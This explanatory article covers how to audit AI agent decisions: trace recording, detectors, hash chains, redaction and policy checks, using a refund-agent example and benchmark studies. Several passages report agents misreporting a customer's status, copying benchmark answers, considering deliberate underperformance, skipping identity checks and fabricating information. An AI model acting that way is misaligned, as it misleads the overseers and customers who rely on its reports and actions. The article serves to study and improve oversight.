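# Audit tools for reviewing AI agent decisions, and how much human reviewers can check

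## What an audit of agent decisions involves

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write software and pay out money. A large deployment can complete thousands of tasks a day, and *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes checking them all by hand as infeasible. An audit of agent decisions is an attempt to establish from stored evidence what an agent did, whether it decided well and whether it followed its operator's rules. People can read only a small part of that evidence.

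In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who or what was responsible for a breach. A system is auditable when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. In their example, an office agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something private. Without a usable record, the company can't explain the email or say who is responsible for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses auditability in nearly the same sense, and adds that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct decisions while the agent is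 still working as well as afterwards.

### One refund, from request to payment

A customer writes to an online shop that her $240 coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's agent already has a list of tools it may call and instructions that include the refund policy. It asks for her order number and email address, then looks up the order in a database, which returns the price, the delivery date and the name on the account. The agent tells her that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery and asks whether to refund her card. She agrees. Because the refund is over $200, the agent uses a tool to send the case to a supervisor, who approves it. The agent then calls the payment service, receives a confirmation number and tells the customer that $240 is on its way.

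A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instructions to the last message. The trace is the stored record of the run, made up of inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and metadata such as times. Researchers also use "log", "transcript" and "trajectory" for much the same thing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into what the agent received before it acted, the loop of model outputs and tool results, and the final result with any grade. They do this because an agent's instructions often come from several places at once, and a reviewer who lacks some of them may be unable to tell whether a step was allowed.

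Even a run this short involves several decisions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading information, changing records and communicating with the user, and attaches audit questions to each. In the refund case, an auditor would ask whether the agent verified the customer's identity before opening her order, whether the policy is really 30 days, whether the approval existed before the payment went out, and whether the $240 in the last message matches the amount the payment service recorded.

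The auditor answers these questions from the trace because the agent's own summary can be wrong. In one simulated airline case that Cao and colleagues describe, a passenger with ordinary membership insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent, running on GPT-5, had retrieved a profile that listed her membership as "regular", but it still transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run received full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and had not changed the database. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long instruction documents, reports more generally that the agent's self-report was the least reliable part of the record.

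### Before the action, after the run, and once a month

The supervisor in the refund case answered an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent takes it. This is the only kind of human check that can stop the payment, but it catches a narrow range of errors. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In the default set-up, the software around the agent submitted a case only after the simulated customer had confirmed its details. This ensured that the submitted details matched the confirmed ones, but it couldn't prevent the agent from failing to disclose something or making a wrong promise earlier in the conversation, and the agents often made these mistakes.

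Review of a finished run comes later. A person opens one trace, perhaps because a customer complained or an automated check flagged it, and can follow the whole run, including what happened after the payment. A periodic audit covers many runs, such as a month's worth. It relies on counts, comparisons and samples, and reviewers read few traces in full.

What a review can find depends on when it happens. Nian and colleagues point out that inspection before deployment covers code and settings but no actual behaviour, and that reviewers can observe and block live actions during a run. After a run, reviewers can combine evidence from many systems, but they cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured. Nian and colleagues use "auditing" to mean reviews of finished runs and periodic audits. Approval prompts are a control, and they matter to an auditor mainly as evidence about human attention. A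 recorded approval proves that somebody clicked a button, but not how closely that person looked.

### Right decisions, patterns of error, and rules

An auditor may want to know whether a particular decision was right, whether errors form a pattern across many decisions, or whether the agent followed the rules. Agents do well on one of these criteria and poorly on another more often than one might expect.

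Two runs from the banking part of CXBench end with identical records of a correctly filed dispute over an unauthorised transaction, so a check of the result accepts both. In one, the agent tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, a notice that US banking rules require in such a case. In the other, the agent leaves the notice out. This is a process violation, a step that breaks a rule whether or not the final result is correct. Yu and colleagues ran seven models through the tasks, for a total of 840 runs. Of the 582 runs that reached the correct result, 466 (80%) failed the process checks.

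Studies of other benchmarks had similar results. Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of three models' successful runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them.

These percentages need careful reading because the customers were simulated, language models did most of the grading, and a breach could count however slight it was. The grading held up fairly well where people checked it. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed 124. In the Claude runs that Sharma and colleagues studied, 449 of 723 recorded violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few shops would worry about. They also found seven instances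 in which another model, o4-mini, changed accounts without the required identity check. Yu and colleagues note that failing a check in their benchmark does not establish legal non-compliance. The studies give good reason to distrust a correct result as evidence of a correct process, but they provide a poor estimate of how often a real refund agent breaks a rule that matters.

An agent can also follow the rules it is checked against and still make a bad decision. Suppose a customer paid $120 and the agent refunds $180. The refund is too small to need a supervisor's approval, and the agent described the refund policy accurately, so it broke neither rule, but the shop loses $60. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes checks for refunds larger than the customer's payment, skipped security questions, and exceptions granted in response to emotional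 appeals. A shop can add rules like these, but someone has to think of them first.

The right decision is not always obvious, either. When Kirgis and colleagues re-examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, they found faults in 25, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so much of what had looked like bad decisions by agents was the result of faulty marking.

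A reviewer can judge every run correctly and still miss a pattern across runs. For example, an agent might give one customer four refunds of $190 in one month, each for a damaged item. Each refund looks fine alone, but together they come to $760 that no supervisor has seen. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the same difficulty within a single workflow, where each step can pass its own check while the whole breaks the policy. This happens because a check limited to the current step cannot evaluate a property that depends on earlier ones. A single improper exception could also look like goodwill, but Kirgis and colleagues compared how often two models made them. On 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo gave an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal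 success scores.

If an agent misleads one customer in 200, a reviewer can't tell from that rate whether the coffee-machine buyer was misled. Only her trace can show that, and sometimes even the trace isn't enough. Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict besides "comply" and "violate", "undecidable", for cases where the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. For example, if the shop's software never stores approvals, a reviewer can't determine from other logs whether the supervisor agreed.

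### Four measures

People cannot read everything, so audits rely on detectors. A detector is any automated check that uses fixed rules or a language model to look for a pattern in traces. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls it a scanner. A flag is a detector's report that a run may contain a problem. A rubric is the written definition, with examples, that a person or detector uses to decide whether a run shows a given behaviour.

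Suppose 10 runs out of 100 contain a false statement about refunds. The base rate, the share of all runs that contain the problem, is 10%. A detector flags 12 runs, and 8 of them contain a false statement. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that contain the problem, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of problem runs that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, in this case on four runs with no false statement, and low recall leaves harm undiscovered, in this case to two misled customers.

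Precision and recall both depend on which outcome is counted as the problem. Yu and colleagues compared their language-model judge with a human expert on 120 traces. For failed runs, the judge had a precision of 95% and a recall of 89%. For passed runs, its precision was only 70%. By calculation from their percentages, the judge passed 33 runs, 10 of which the expert had failed. The team had also used the same traces to refine the judge, so the figures may overstate its accuracy. About 78% of the traces in this set were failures, but where violations are rare, there are many more sound runs to flag by mistake, and even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than true ones.

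Kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Say that two reviewers read the same 100 runs, each marks 10 as violations, and they give the same label to 90. Two people marking 10 runs each at random would agree on about 82, mostly because both would leave the same runs unmarked. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

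kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa doesn't measure whether reviewers are right, so two who misunderstand the policy in the same way can still score very high.

### A refund agent with 40,000 runs a month

Now give the shop's agent 40,000 runs a month, far more than anyone there can read, and two reviewers. The numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. The shop has two rules:

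- Rule A: a refund above $200 needs recorded supervisor approval.
- Rule B: the agent must not misstate the refund policy to a customer.

The agent breaks rule B in 0.5% of runs, or 200 runs a month. The auditors do not know this. They have to use the traces to estimate how common the problem is and to find which customers it affected.

Rule A concerns what the agent did, and a program can check it by comparing the amount of each refund with the approval on file. Rule B concerns what the agent said, so a person or a language model has to compare the agent's statements with the policy. Cao and colleagues call the first kind of check policy compliance and the second policy faithfulness. One of their agents told a passenger about a "48-hour free cancellation window" that the airline's policy did not contain. Misstatements of policy made up between 26% and 48% of the errors in the successful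 airline runs they examined by hand, depending on the model. In CXBench, 466 runs had a correct result but a faulty process. Fixed rules alone would have caught 137 of them, and only the language-model judge caught the other 329. A shop that checked only rule A could miss most errors, even if it checked that rule perfectly. Real companies have longer lists of rules, some of them imposed by law.

### The order of the work

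The steps of an audit are, in order, recording, checking rules, exploring, detecting, sampling, reading and investigating. Recording comes first because later steps can use only what the software has stored. The shop then uses a program to check all 40,000 runs against rule A, which takes little effort. Next, the auditors explore by reading a few dozen traces and looking over simple statistics without a particular fault in mind, because the rules cover only problems that someone has already thought of.

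They design the detectors around what they find there. For example, Dubois and colleagues describe a test of agents on security puzzles in which scores were unexpectedly low. They read some traces and saw agents refusing to continue. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few such cases, but agents phrased their refusals in too many ways for the search to work, so the team wrote a rubric with four grades of refusal and had a language model apply it. For the shop, the corresponding step is to build a detector for misstatements of the refund policy and measure its precision and recall against human labels.

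Next the auditors draw a sample, which has to include runs that the detector did not flag, because the violations it missed are among them. The two reviewers read the sampled traces and label them by the rubric. The auditors then investigate what caused each confirmed violation, how many other customers it affected, and whether a proposed fix removes it. In practice, auditors may return to earlier steps. When Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal detector against human labels, they noticed that some agents gave up and declared the puzzle unsolvable, so they rewrote the rubric to count this as a refusal and ran the detector again.

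## What to record so that a decision can be checked later

Rule A requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200. The two reviewers at the online shop can check it only if the software stored both the amount and the approval. If either is missing, the shop can start recording it for next month's runs, but the reviewers still can't check the rule for the 40,000 runs that have already finished. The shop therefore has to choose what to record before it knows which decisions somebody will question.

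### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs, and different audit questions depend on each. The inputs include the agent's instructions, the text of the refund policy, the tools it could call, and the conditions under which the software ends a run. Instructions from different places can conflict. In one evaluation they describe, one prompt asked the agent to abstain while another encouraged it to return as much context as possible, and the conflict lowered its accuracy. A reviewer who saw only one prompt would have blamed the agent. If the agent never asked a supervisor, the tool list shows whether it had any means of asking.

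For each step of execution, the trace needs to include the model's output, the name of the tool, the arguments (the values passed to the tool, such as an order number and an amount), and the result or error that came back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. A fault in the harness could make the action taken differ from the one the model wrote, so both are worth storing.

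If the shop doesn't store arguments, its auditors can see that the agent paid a refund but not how much, and they can't apply rule A. If it doesn't store results, they can't tell whether the agent misread the order or the database was wrong. In the airline case from the previous section, the agent's note about a "Gold member" would have looked accurate without the stored profile that contradicted it.

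When a log leaves out error messages, reviewers can easily blame the wrong component. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in tool use account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved performance on one security test by 10% by installing missing software packages. If they had stored only the agents' commands and final answers, the failures would have looked like a lack of skill.

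Outputs are the final message or result, the reason the run stopped, and any grade. The final message shows what the agent told the customer it had done. The reason for stopping shows whether the agent ended the run or the software cut it off at a time limit. Auditors need the outcome of each run to check whether a behaviour, such as skipping the order lookup, is more common in runs that fail.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes too. A scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers in the CORE-Bench benchmark understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. An auditor could hardly have found either mistake from a record that contained only "fail". The shop needs the same records for its own reviewers. If they revise their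 rubric in October, they need to know which version they used for the September labels.

### What operational logs leave out

Engineers keep logs mainly to find slow or broken services. These logs usually cover times, error codes and costs well, but often omit facts an auditor needs.

The record needs to include the version of everything that could have influenced the decision. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 15 September, an auditor who compares a run from 9 September with the current policy will wrongly conclude that the agent misstated the period when it quoted 30 days. Model and prompt versions also help auditors find the causes of errors. If violations double in the same week that the shop edits its prompt and its provider updates the model, auditors need the stored versions to separate the runs before and after each change.

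Logs may also fail to show whose authority the agent used. A payment service might receive every request from a single account named "refund-agent", whether the agent was acting for a customer, for a shop employee or on a supervisor's approval. The trace should record the account, the person the agent acted for and the limits on what the agent was permitted to do. Otherwise auditors may find that a payment broke the rules but be unable to tell who was responsible.

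Agents can hand work to other agents. The refund agent might send a photograph of the cracked machine to a sub-agent that judges damage, and receive the answer "damage confirmed". If the two traces aren't linked, the auditors can't find out what the sub-agent saw or why it answered as it did. Tracing the decision is harder when another company runs the sub-agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work with agents that others govern, so the shop would need a contract that gives it access to the other company's records.

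The trace should show what the model received at each step, or at least what the software removed and when. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation the software may delete early messages or replace them with a summary, a process called compaction. Auditors can easily overlook this. Suppose a customer mentions at the start that she has already received a partial refund, and the software drops this message before the agent decides. An auditor reading the full conversation would conclude that the agent ignored her, when the model no longer had the message.

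The last common omission is the state of the outside system before and after an action. Suppose the agent requests a $240 refund from the payment service, receives a timeout error, and tries again successfully. The trace contains one failure and one success. If the first request went through despite the error, the customer has received $480, and the extra refund is visible only in the payment service's own balance.

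A complete record of the coffee-machine refund could look like this, with invented values:

| Part of the record | What the shop stores |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact model release; prompt 31; refund policy 14 |
| Instructions and tools | Full text of the prompt and policy; descriptions of the order lookup, supervisor and payment tools |
| Authority | Shop's refund account, acting for customer C-5127; approval needed above $200 |
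| Request | 9 September, 10:02: machine arrived cracked, customer wants a refund |
| Order lookup | Arguments: order 88213 and email address. Result: $240, delivered 4 September, name on account. No error |
| Message to customer | Shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery; customer agrees to a card refund |
| Supervisor request | Arguments: order 88213, $240, damaged. Result: approved by supervisor S-04 at 10:09 |
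| Payment | Arguments: order 88213, $240. Result: confirmation R-60934 at 10:10. No error |
| Payment service's balance | Refunded on this order: $0 before, $240 after |
| Dropped context; sub-agents | None; none |
| Final message and stop reason | $240 is on its way; agent ended the run |
| Grading | Rule A: pass, with the amount, approval and version of the check. Rule B: not yet reviewed |

The word "none" in the row on dropped context is useful evidence because an empty field could mean either that the software dropped nothing or that nobody recorded what it dropped.

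### Shared formats

Agent frameworks store traces in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes common names and formats called semantic conventions. The basic unit of a trace is a span, which records one operation's start and end times and links to the operation that started it. Under the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the refund would appear as an "invoke_agent" span, with spans beneath it for calls to the model and to each tool. If a sub-agent took part, its span could link back to the agent that called it.

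The default settings are poor for auditing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises developers of recording software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because this text is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A shop that accepted the defaults would typically record the name of the payment tool, the time and the amount of text the model processed, but not the $240, so it could not check either of its rules.

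For live systems with sensitive data or a large volume of traces, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it on the span. The shop can then set different access rules for the text and the technical data. Opting in doesn't guarantee a complete trace. The recording software may filter or truncate messages, and OpenTelemetry advises against storing full tool definitions by default because of their size. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of spans to save money. Under the conventions, a company may be able to attach its own code for uploading the text, which should run even for spans that the system discards. To check rule A on every refund, the shop needs such code or has to exempt refunds from sampling.

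OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the agent's version, the prompt's name, and an evaluator's score and explanation. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, and gives "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. It has no dedicated field for the version of a company's policy, the authority behind an action, the context that software dropped, or the state of an outside system. A company can add its own fields for these, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

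The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and by 21 August they were still in development with no official release. Names may change, so the shop should store the version of the conventions with every trace. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway (a service that sits between a company's software and its model providers), but acknowledges that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the refund agent looks up orders directly in the shop's database, the gateway does not record the lookup.

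A team with traces in several formats can analyze them together in *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' tool for searching and classifying agent transcripts. It reads traces from the evaluation framework Inspect, from monitoring platforms such as LangSmith, Arize Phoenix, MLFlow and W&B Weave, and from the coding agent Claude Code. For other sources, a programmer can write an import function. The tool can handle runs with several agents and runs in which the software compacted the context. Importing a trace can't restore fields that the original platform never stored.

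Auditors also have to check how much of a trace reaches the detector. Inspect Scout has a function that converts a conversation into text for a language model to read. By default, it leaves out system messages, where developers usually put an agent's instructions. If the shop's refund policy is in the system message, a detector for rule B that uses this default can't compare the agent's statements with the policy, even though the trace contains it.

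### Making changes detectable

A stored trace is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it after a complaint. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any record into a short value, and even a small change to the record gives a different value. In a chain, each record also stores the hash of the one before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that stored value:

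hash of record n = H(content of record n, hash of record n − 1)

A toy version shows the effect. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the amount in the current record, and dividing by 997. The first record uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose the order lookup returned $240, the supervisor approved only $180, and the agent paid $240 anyway.

1. The lookup record has the hash 240.
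2. The approval record stores 240 as the previous hash. Its own hash is the remainder of 31 × 240 + 180, which is 641.
3. The payment record stores 641. Its own hash is the remainder of 31 × 641 + 240, which is 171.

An employee changes the approval from $180 to $240 to hide the breach. The hash of the edited record is 701, but the payment record still stores the original hash, 641, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The employee could replace 641 with 701 in the payment record, but that changes the payment record's own hash from 171 to 37, so every later record would have to be updated too. In this toy version, someone could find a different record with the same hash in a few seconds, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

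Someone who controls the whole log can still edit a record and recalculate the hashes from that record onwards. The shop therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone who can't edit the log, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor holds the hash 171 and the log now ends in 37, someone has changed the log. The auditor's copy also exposes the deletion of records from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

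A hash chain protects only what the software wrote. If a faulty program records an approval that no supervisor gave, the chain preserves the false entry. If recording starts only after the agent's first tool call, or misses a run, the remaining records still form a valid chain. To find such gaps, auditors need evidence from a separate system. They could compare the payment service's list of refunds with the traces to find refunds with no recorded run and runs that report a different amount.

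### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially valuable because an agent's intentions often appear there before the agent acts on them. In tests of online research, some agents wrote that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied the answers from it. In another test, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answer alone would not have revealed that it had considered underperforming.

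A model's written reasoning can be incomplete because the model generates it much as it generates the rest of its output, and nothing ensures that it mentions every factor that influenced the action. The provider may also withhold the reasoning or return only a summary. The customer may get little more than a count of the reasoning tokens (small pieces of text), for which OpenTelemetry has a field. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so auditors shouldn't assume that written reasoning will stay as informative as it has been. Reid and colleagues argue more broadly that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

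Reasoning is therefore most useful as a lead. If the refund agent writes that the machine arrived 12 days ago and the order lookup returned a date 41 days ago, the auditors should rely on the lookup. The reasoning still suggests that the agent misread the date rather than knowingly made an exception. An explicit plan to get around the supervisor would justify reading the run closely. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence, and it can't show that the agent followed the rules.

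### Privacy and access

More complete traces reveal more about customers. A refund conversation can contain a name, a home address, card details, or an illness mentioned to explain a late return. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about sensitive information to the fields for messages, tool arguments and tool results, the fields auditors need most. Kirgis and colleagues propose combining anonymisation with restricted access for independent evaluators.

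Redaction means removing or masking sensitive details, and how much it limits an audit depends on how the shop does it. If the software replaces every name and email address with "[removed]", a reviewer can't check whether the agent matched the customer to the right account, or notice that one person received four refunds of $190 in a month. Using the same substitute for a customer in every run, such as C-5127, preserves that pattern. The software can also compare the customer's email address with the one on the account before masking both, and store the result as "match", although the auditors then have to trust the comparison. Some details, such as full card numbers, are of so little use to an audit that the shop should never store them in a trace.

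Heavier redaction can make an audit impossible. TrueFoundry's gateway has a setting that removes request and response content from exported traces but keeps token counts, response times and model details. An auditor with only this export could count the model calls and measure their cost, but couldn't judge any statement about the refund policy.

Role-based access lets the shop keep more of the evidence because it limits who can see each part. Engineers could see times and errors, the two reviewers could read conversations with substitute names, and one investigator could look up the real customer when the shop needs to repay or inform her. Requesting an identity takes time, so a reviewer who has to do it for each doubtful case will probably look into fewer identities. The shop should also log every lookup, since the traces contain personal data that an employee could misuse.

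The law may require the shop to keep some records for a fixed period and erase others, but removing a customer's message from the hash chain looks the same as tampering. The shop can avoid this by storing the text outside the chain and putting only its hash in the chained record. After the text is deleted, the chain remains valid and still shows that a message existed. For short details such as a telephone number, the software should add a long random value before it calculates the hash, and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover the number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

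## Turning policies and laws into checks on each run

Once the shop has complete traces, it can compare what the agent did with what the shop's rules require. However, written policies are rarely precise enough for this. A single sentence may contain several duties, some exceptions may be known only to a manager, and words such as "promptly" have no agreed meaning. Before the auditors can apply a policy to 40,000 runs, someone has to turn it into checks, which are procedures that each take one run and return a verdict.

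### Splitting a rule into obligations

Rule A, that a refund above $200 needs recorded supervisor approval, contains at least three obligations: the approval must concern this order, cover the full amount and come before the payment. A supervisor could approve a refund on a different order, approve $180 when the agent paid $240, or approve the refund an hour after the agent paid it. It helps to check the obligations separately, because a late approval and a missing one probably have different causes.

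Each obligation needs a condition that states when it applies. If the shop's management has approved in advance all refunds for products under a safety recall, those refunds need no supervisor, so the condition has to exclude them. Writing the condition often exposes questions that the policy's author never considered. For example, rule A doesn't specify whether two $120 refunds on the same order count as a refund above $200. The shop decides that the limit applies to the total refunded on an order, and it records who decided this and when. If the shop left the decision to the auditors, they would be making policy while appearing only to apply it.

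The auditors then name the evidence that will show whether the obligation was met. For the amount, they use the payment service's record rather than the agent's own message. Finally, they choose who or what decides. Fixed rules suit numbers, times and account names, while a language model is better for interpreting messages. People are needed when the policy calls for discretion or the other methods can't settle a case.

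| Obligation | When it applies | Evidence | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before payment | More than $200 refunded on an order, no recall | Payment amount and time; approval, amount and time | Fixed rule |
| Identity check before opening an order | Every order lookup | Email address given; email address on the account | Fixed rule |
| No misstatement of the refund policy | Any message that describes refund terms | Agent's messages; policy version in force | Language model, with a person for doubtful cases |
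| "Reasonable" treatment of hardship requests | Customer asks for an exception because of illness or similar | Whole conversation; earlier decisions on similar requests | Person |

A language model could apply rule A as well, but it would cost more than a database query and might occasionally misread a number.

### Rule A as a query on all 40,000 runs

The program for rule A puts each run through a series of tests and stops at the first one that gives a verdict:

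1. If the agent paid no refund, the rule does not apply.
2. If the record lacks the amount, the verdict is "cannot be determined".
3. If the total refunded on the order is $200 or less, the rule does not apply.
4. If the product was on the recall list that day, the run is exempt.
5. If an authorised supervisor approved at least this total for this order before the payment, the agent complied.
6. If the approval system was working and holds no such approval, the agent violated the rule.
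7. In all other cases, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

The order of the tests matters because a program that checked for approvals before the recall list would report every recalled product above $200 as a violation. The sixth test needs care too, because a missing approval is good evidence of a violation only if the system would have stored one. If the approval system was offline for part of an afternoon, the auditors can't tell whether the agent skipped the supervisor or the software lost her answer. The missing record is still a fault, but it may be in the shop's logging.

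With invented numbers, a month's results could look like this:

| Verdict | Runs |
|---|---|
| Does not apply | 36,900 |
| Exempt (recall) | 140 |
| Complied | 2,921 |
| Violated | 27 |
| Cannot be determined | 12 |
| Total | 40,000 |

Of the 27 violations, 15 had no approval, 8 had a late one and 4 had one for too small an amount. Only 2,960 refunds needed an approval, so the violation rate is 0.9%. Dividing by all 40,000 runs would give 0.07%, but most of those runs could not have broken the rule. If all 12 undetermined runs were violations, the rate would be 1.3%. The shop should report both 0.9% and 1.3%, since counting undetermined runs as compliant would lower the reported rate whenever its logging got worse.

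### Rule B as a judgment on text

For rule B, the language model receives the conversation and the version of the refund policy that applied. It lists each statement the agent made about refund terms, finds the matching policy clause, compares the two and returns a verdict that quotes both passages. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the trace and in the policy, which catches quotations the model made up.

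"We refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery" matches the policy. "Within 30 days of purchase" is a misstatement because it shortens the period. The shop has to decide how to treat other cases. It counts a term that isn't in the policy as a misstatement if the agent presents it as shop policy. It counts an omission only if it makes the rest of the answer misleading. For example, the agent might tell a customer on day 29 that there is no hurry, without mentioning that the period ends the next day.

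A search for wrong numbers would also flag some truthful replies. An agent that writes "You mentioned 60 days, but the period is 30" repeats a wrong number to correct it. An agent might also offer a refund on day 35 because a supervisor allowed it, which is truthful provided the agent describes the offer as an exception.

The language model should also be allowed to answer "cannot be determined", because if it must choose between pass and fail, it will have to guess when evidence is missing. The auditors should ask for the reason with the verdict. If the trace lacks a message or a policy version, engineers have to repair the recording. If the policy is ambiguous, its owner has to rewrite it, and more logging won't help. A person reads the undetermined runs, along with those where the quotations don't match. The shop still has to measure how often the model's other verdicts are right.

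### AgentPex: extracting rules from the agent's prompt

Splitting policies by hand takes time, so Sharma and colleagues developed AgentPex at Microsoft Research to automate this. The tool relies on the many checkable rules already in an agent's prompt. It first converts each trace to a common format containing the prompt, tool descriptions and messages. A language model then extracts rules from the prompt and tool descriptions. Output rules limit what the agent may write, and transition rules govern the order or combination of actions. The model also lists forbidden pairs of tool calls and the values that each call may contain. It is instructed to extract only rules that the text states explicitly, and to return an empty list if it finds none. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules.

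The model also reads the customer's task and predicts which tool calls the agent should make and how the records should look at the end. Further language model calls then compare the trace with each set of expectations, list the violations and give a score from 0 to 100.

In one task from the benchmark τ²-bench, an airline customer named Sophia had seven bookings and suspected that some were duplicates. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the conflicts and cancelled the two bookings she chose. The benchmark gave the run full marks. AgentPex found four messages in which the agent both wrote to Sophia and called a tool, and four stylistic lapses, such as a remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also reported that the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

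These findings deserve different weight. The prompt bans combining text with a tool call, but the second lookup comes from the plan that AgentPex predicted, and none of the airline rules that Sharma and colleagues print requires it. A second lookup may well be good practice, but an auditor would need to find a rule requiring it before recording its absence as a breach.

AgentPex combines the separate scores into one:

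final score = the lower of (lowest critical score) and (weighted average of all scores)

Scores for output rules and the predicted plan always count as critical. This prevents good marks elsewhere from hiding a serious failure, but it can also give small faults too much influence. Sophia's run received a final score of 85 because it scored 85 on output rules, and that score reflected only the stylistic lapses. A shop can't tell from the combined score whether its agent broke rule A, so it needs a separate verdict on that rule.

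#### The test on 424 traces

The researchers selected 450 runs from τ²-bench, 50 for each of three models in each of the airline, retail and telecom domains. They discarded runs with incomplete judgments, which left 424. They had aimed for a success rate of about 35%, so the set doesn't represent ordinary use. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) are now old. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the runs.

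τ²-bench compares the final database and the agent's communication with reference answers, and an agent can reach the same final state by several routes. In 11 instances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up prices in its message instead of using the calculator tool that the prompt required. If the sum was right, the benchmark had nothing to object to. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate of fabricated information. The refund agent could hide a breach in the same way. If a supervisor approves $240 a minute after the agent has paid it, the shop's database contains one payment and one approval, just as it would if the agent had waited. Only the times reveal the difference.

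The three models had similar success rates on the benchmark, between 37.5% and 41.4%, but they differed in how they worked. On transition rules, o4-mini scored 80.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 59.2. Yet o4-mini was the only model that skipped required identity checks. A company choosing by the best average for following procedure would have picked o4-mini, despite its having the most worrying violation.

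#### How well the researchers checked it

The human checks were small and covered only telecom runs. Annotators examined 15 of AgentPex's judgments on output rules, 13 of which reported violations, and found no false alarms. They could see AgentPex's verdict and score as they read the trace, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even without that problem, 13 correct flags out of 13 are statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about one in five flags. The other two judgments were of compliant runs, which are far too few to estimate how many violations AgentPex misses.

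The team also sampled ten extracted rules and found nine fully supported by the prompt. The tenth lacked a condition. If an extractor made the same kind of error with rule A, dropping the $200 limit and leaving only "refunds need supervisor approval", it would flag thousands of proper refunds a month. To check for missing rules, the researchers took ten passages from the prompts and found nine of them reflected in the rules. The tenth concerned data formatting.

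Sharma and colleagues then tested whether low scores on output rules could predict failure on the benchmark. Failed runs scored 56.9 on average and successful ones 70.2. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flagging every run below 65 caught 48% of the failures. The scores are a weak substitute for checking results, as the researchers acknowledge, because the trace often doesn't show whether the database ended up right. The test also provides little evidence of how accurately AgentPex finds process violations, because the benchmark doesn't record them.

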